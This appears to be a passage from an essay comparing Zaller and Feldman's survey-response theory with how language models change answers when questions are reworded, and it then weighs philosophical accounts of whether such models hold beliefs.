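Zaller and Feldman tested the theory with two rounds of interviews, a month apart, in which people said what had come to mind as they answered. On three issues, 87% to 96% of people whose remarks all favoured one side gave the same answer in both rounds. The figure was 50% to 59% for people whose remarks were evenly split, although these groups had only 7 to 11 members.

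Conflict within a single interview predicted almost nothing. The teacher sounded certain both times, much like a model that gives the same answer when a question is repeated word for word but a different one when it is reworded. Contrary to one prediction, prompting people to think more before they answered did not make their answers more stable over time. Zaller and Feldman suspect that differences between the groups hid the effect, but they allow that such prompting may really disrupt some people's answers.

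The earlier paper *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1987) suggested that people may interpret the same question so differently that they are "often answering different questions". This is the survey equivalent of an answer that flips because the question was read in two ways.

### Language models as survey respondents

Applied to a language model, Converse's model would divide questions, instead of people, into those that get a fixed answer and those that get random ones. This seems too simple for GPT-4.1, which answered about a quarter of SimpleQA questions correctly under some wordings but not others. Random answers to obscure questions would rarely be right, so the model probably had some relevant information about many of these questions. It could still have guessed among a few plausible candidates on some of them.

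Zaller and Feldman's theory fits these questions better. On each question, a language model would have a central tendency, such as a 55% preference for Canberra, and the wording would push its answer one way or the other. The theory also predicts that context matters most to people who are torn. Zaller and Feldman cite experiments in which earlier questions shifted the answers of people with mixed feelings by 19 percentage points on average and hardly affected others. Similarly, Ok and colleagues found that option order mostly changed a language model's answer when its two leading options were close. Converse's theory may still describe questions on which a language model has learned nothing useful.

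The analogy fails because a voter can have good reasons on both sides of a spending question, so averaging them produces a sensible overall view. Sydney's fame is no reason to think it is Australia's capital, and a model that averages its associations may arrive at the wrong city.

The surveys also repeated identical questions after months or years, while tests of language models usually change the wording. With greedy decoding, changes in the answers come from the new wording and not from a chance selection of ideas. A model without memory starts each conversation in the same state, so earlier conversations cannot influence its reply unless their content is in the prompt. A person who gives two conflicting answers in one interview may notice and correct one of them, but a model cannot do this when the questions arrive in separate conversations.

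### Belief by degrees and in context

Some philosophers would take frequent flips in a model's answers as evidence that it has no belief. Herrmann and Levinstein attribute to Donald Davidson the view that isolated states which don't fit together are not beliefs. If a model's answer about Australia's capital depends on which synonym the question uses, no single answer counts as its view. Smolin and Wilder cite further evidence of incoherence in language models, including that they make contradictory choices when the same problem is described differently and act in ways that don't match their stated beliefs.

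The usual reply is that people fail such tests too. Hase and colleagues argue that a strict definition would exclude many beliefs that people sincerely express, and Herrmann and Levinstein also treat coherence as a matter of degree. This is reasonable, but a graded standard can become too easy to meet. According to Hase and colleagues, Dennett attributes beliefs even to thermostats. Knowing that a model has a belief in this weak sense does little to help a user predict whether the next wording will produce "Canberra". The claim that a model has a belief is more useful when it comes with a measured prediction, as in Smolin and Wilder's test.

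A belief might also belong to a model in a particular conversation rather than to the model as a whole. To test this, Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case five separate times, and asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers on a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. But answers given after one piece of reasoning still helped to predict the answers given after another, so the judgments depended partly on the conversation and partly on the model.

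It makes sense to say that a model's belief varies with context when the context adds evidence or reasoning. This is much less plausible when two prompts differ only in a synonym. If each wording could have its own belief, a model could believe that Australia's capital is Canberra under one wording and Sydney under the other, and no change in its answer would count against it. Its belief under either wording also wouldn't help anyone predict its answer to a third.
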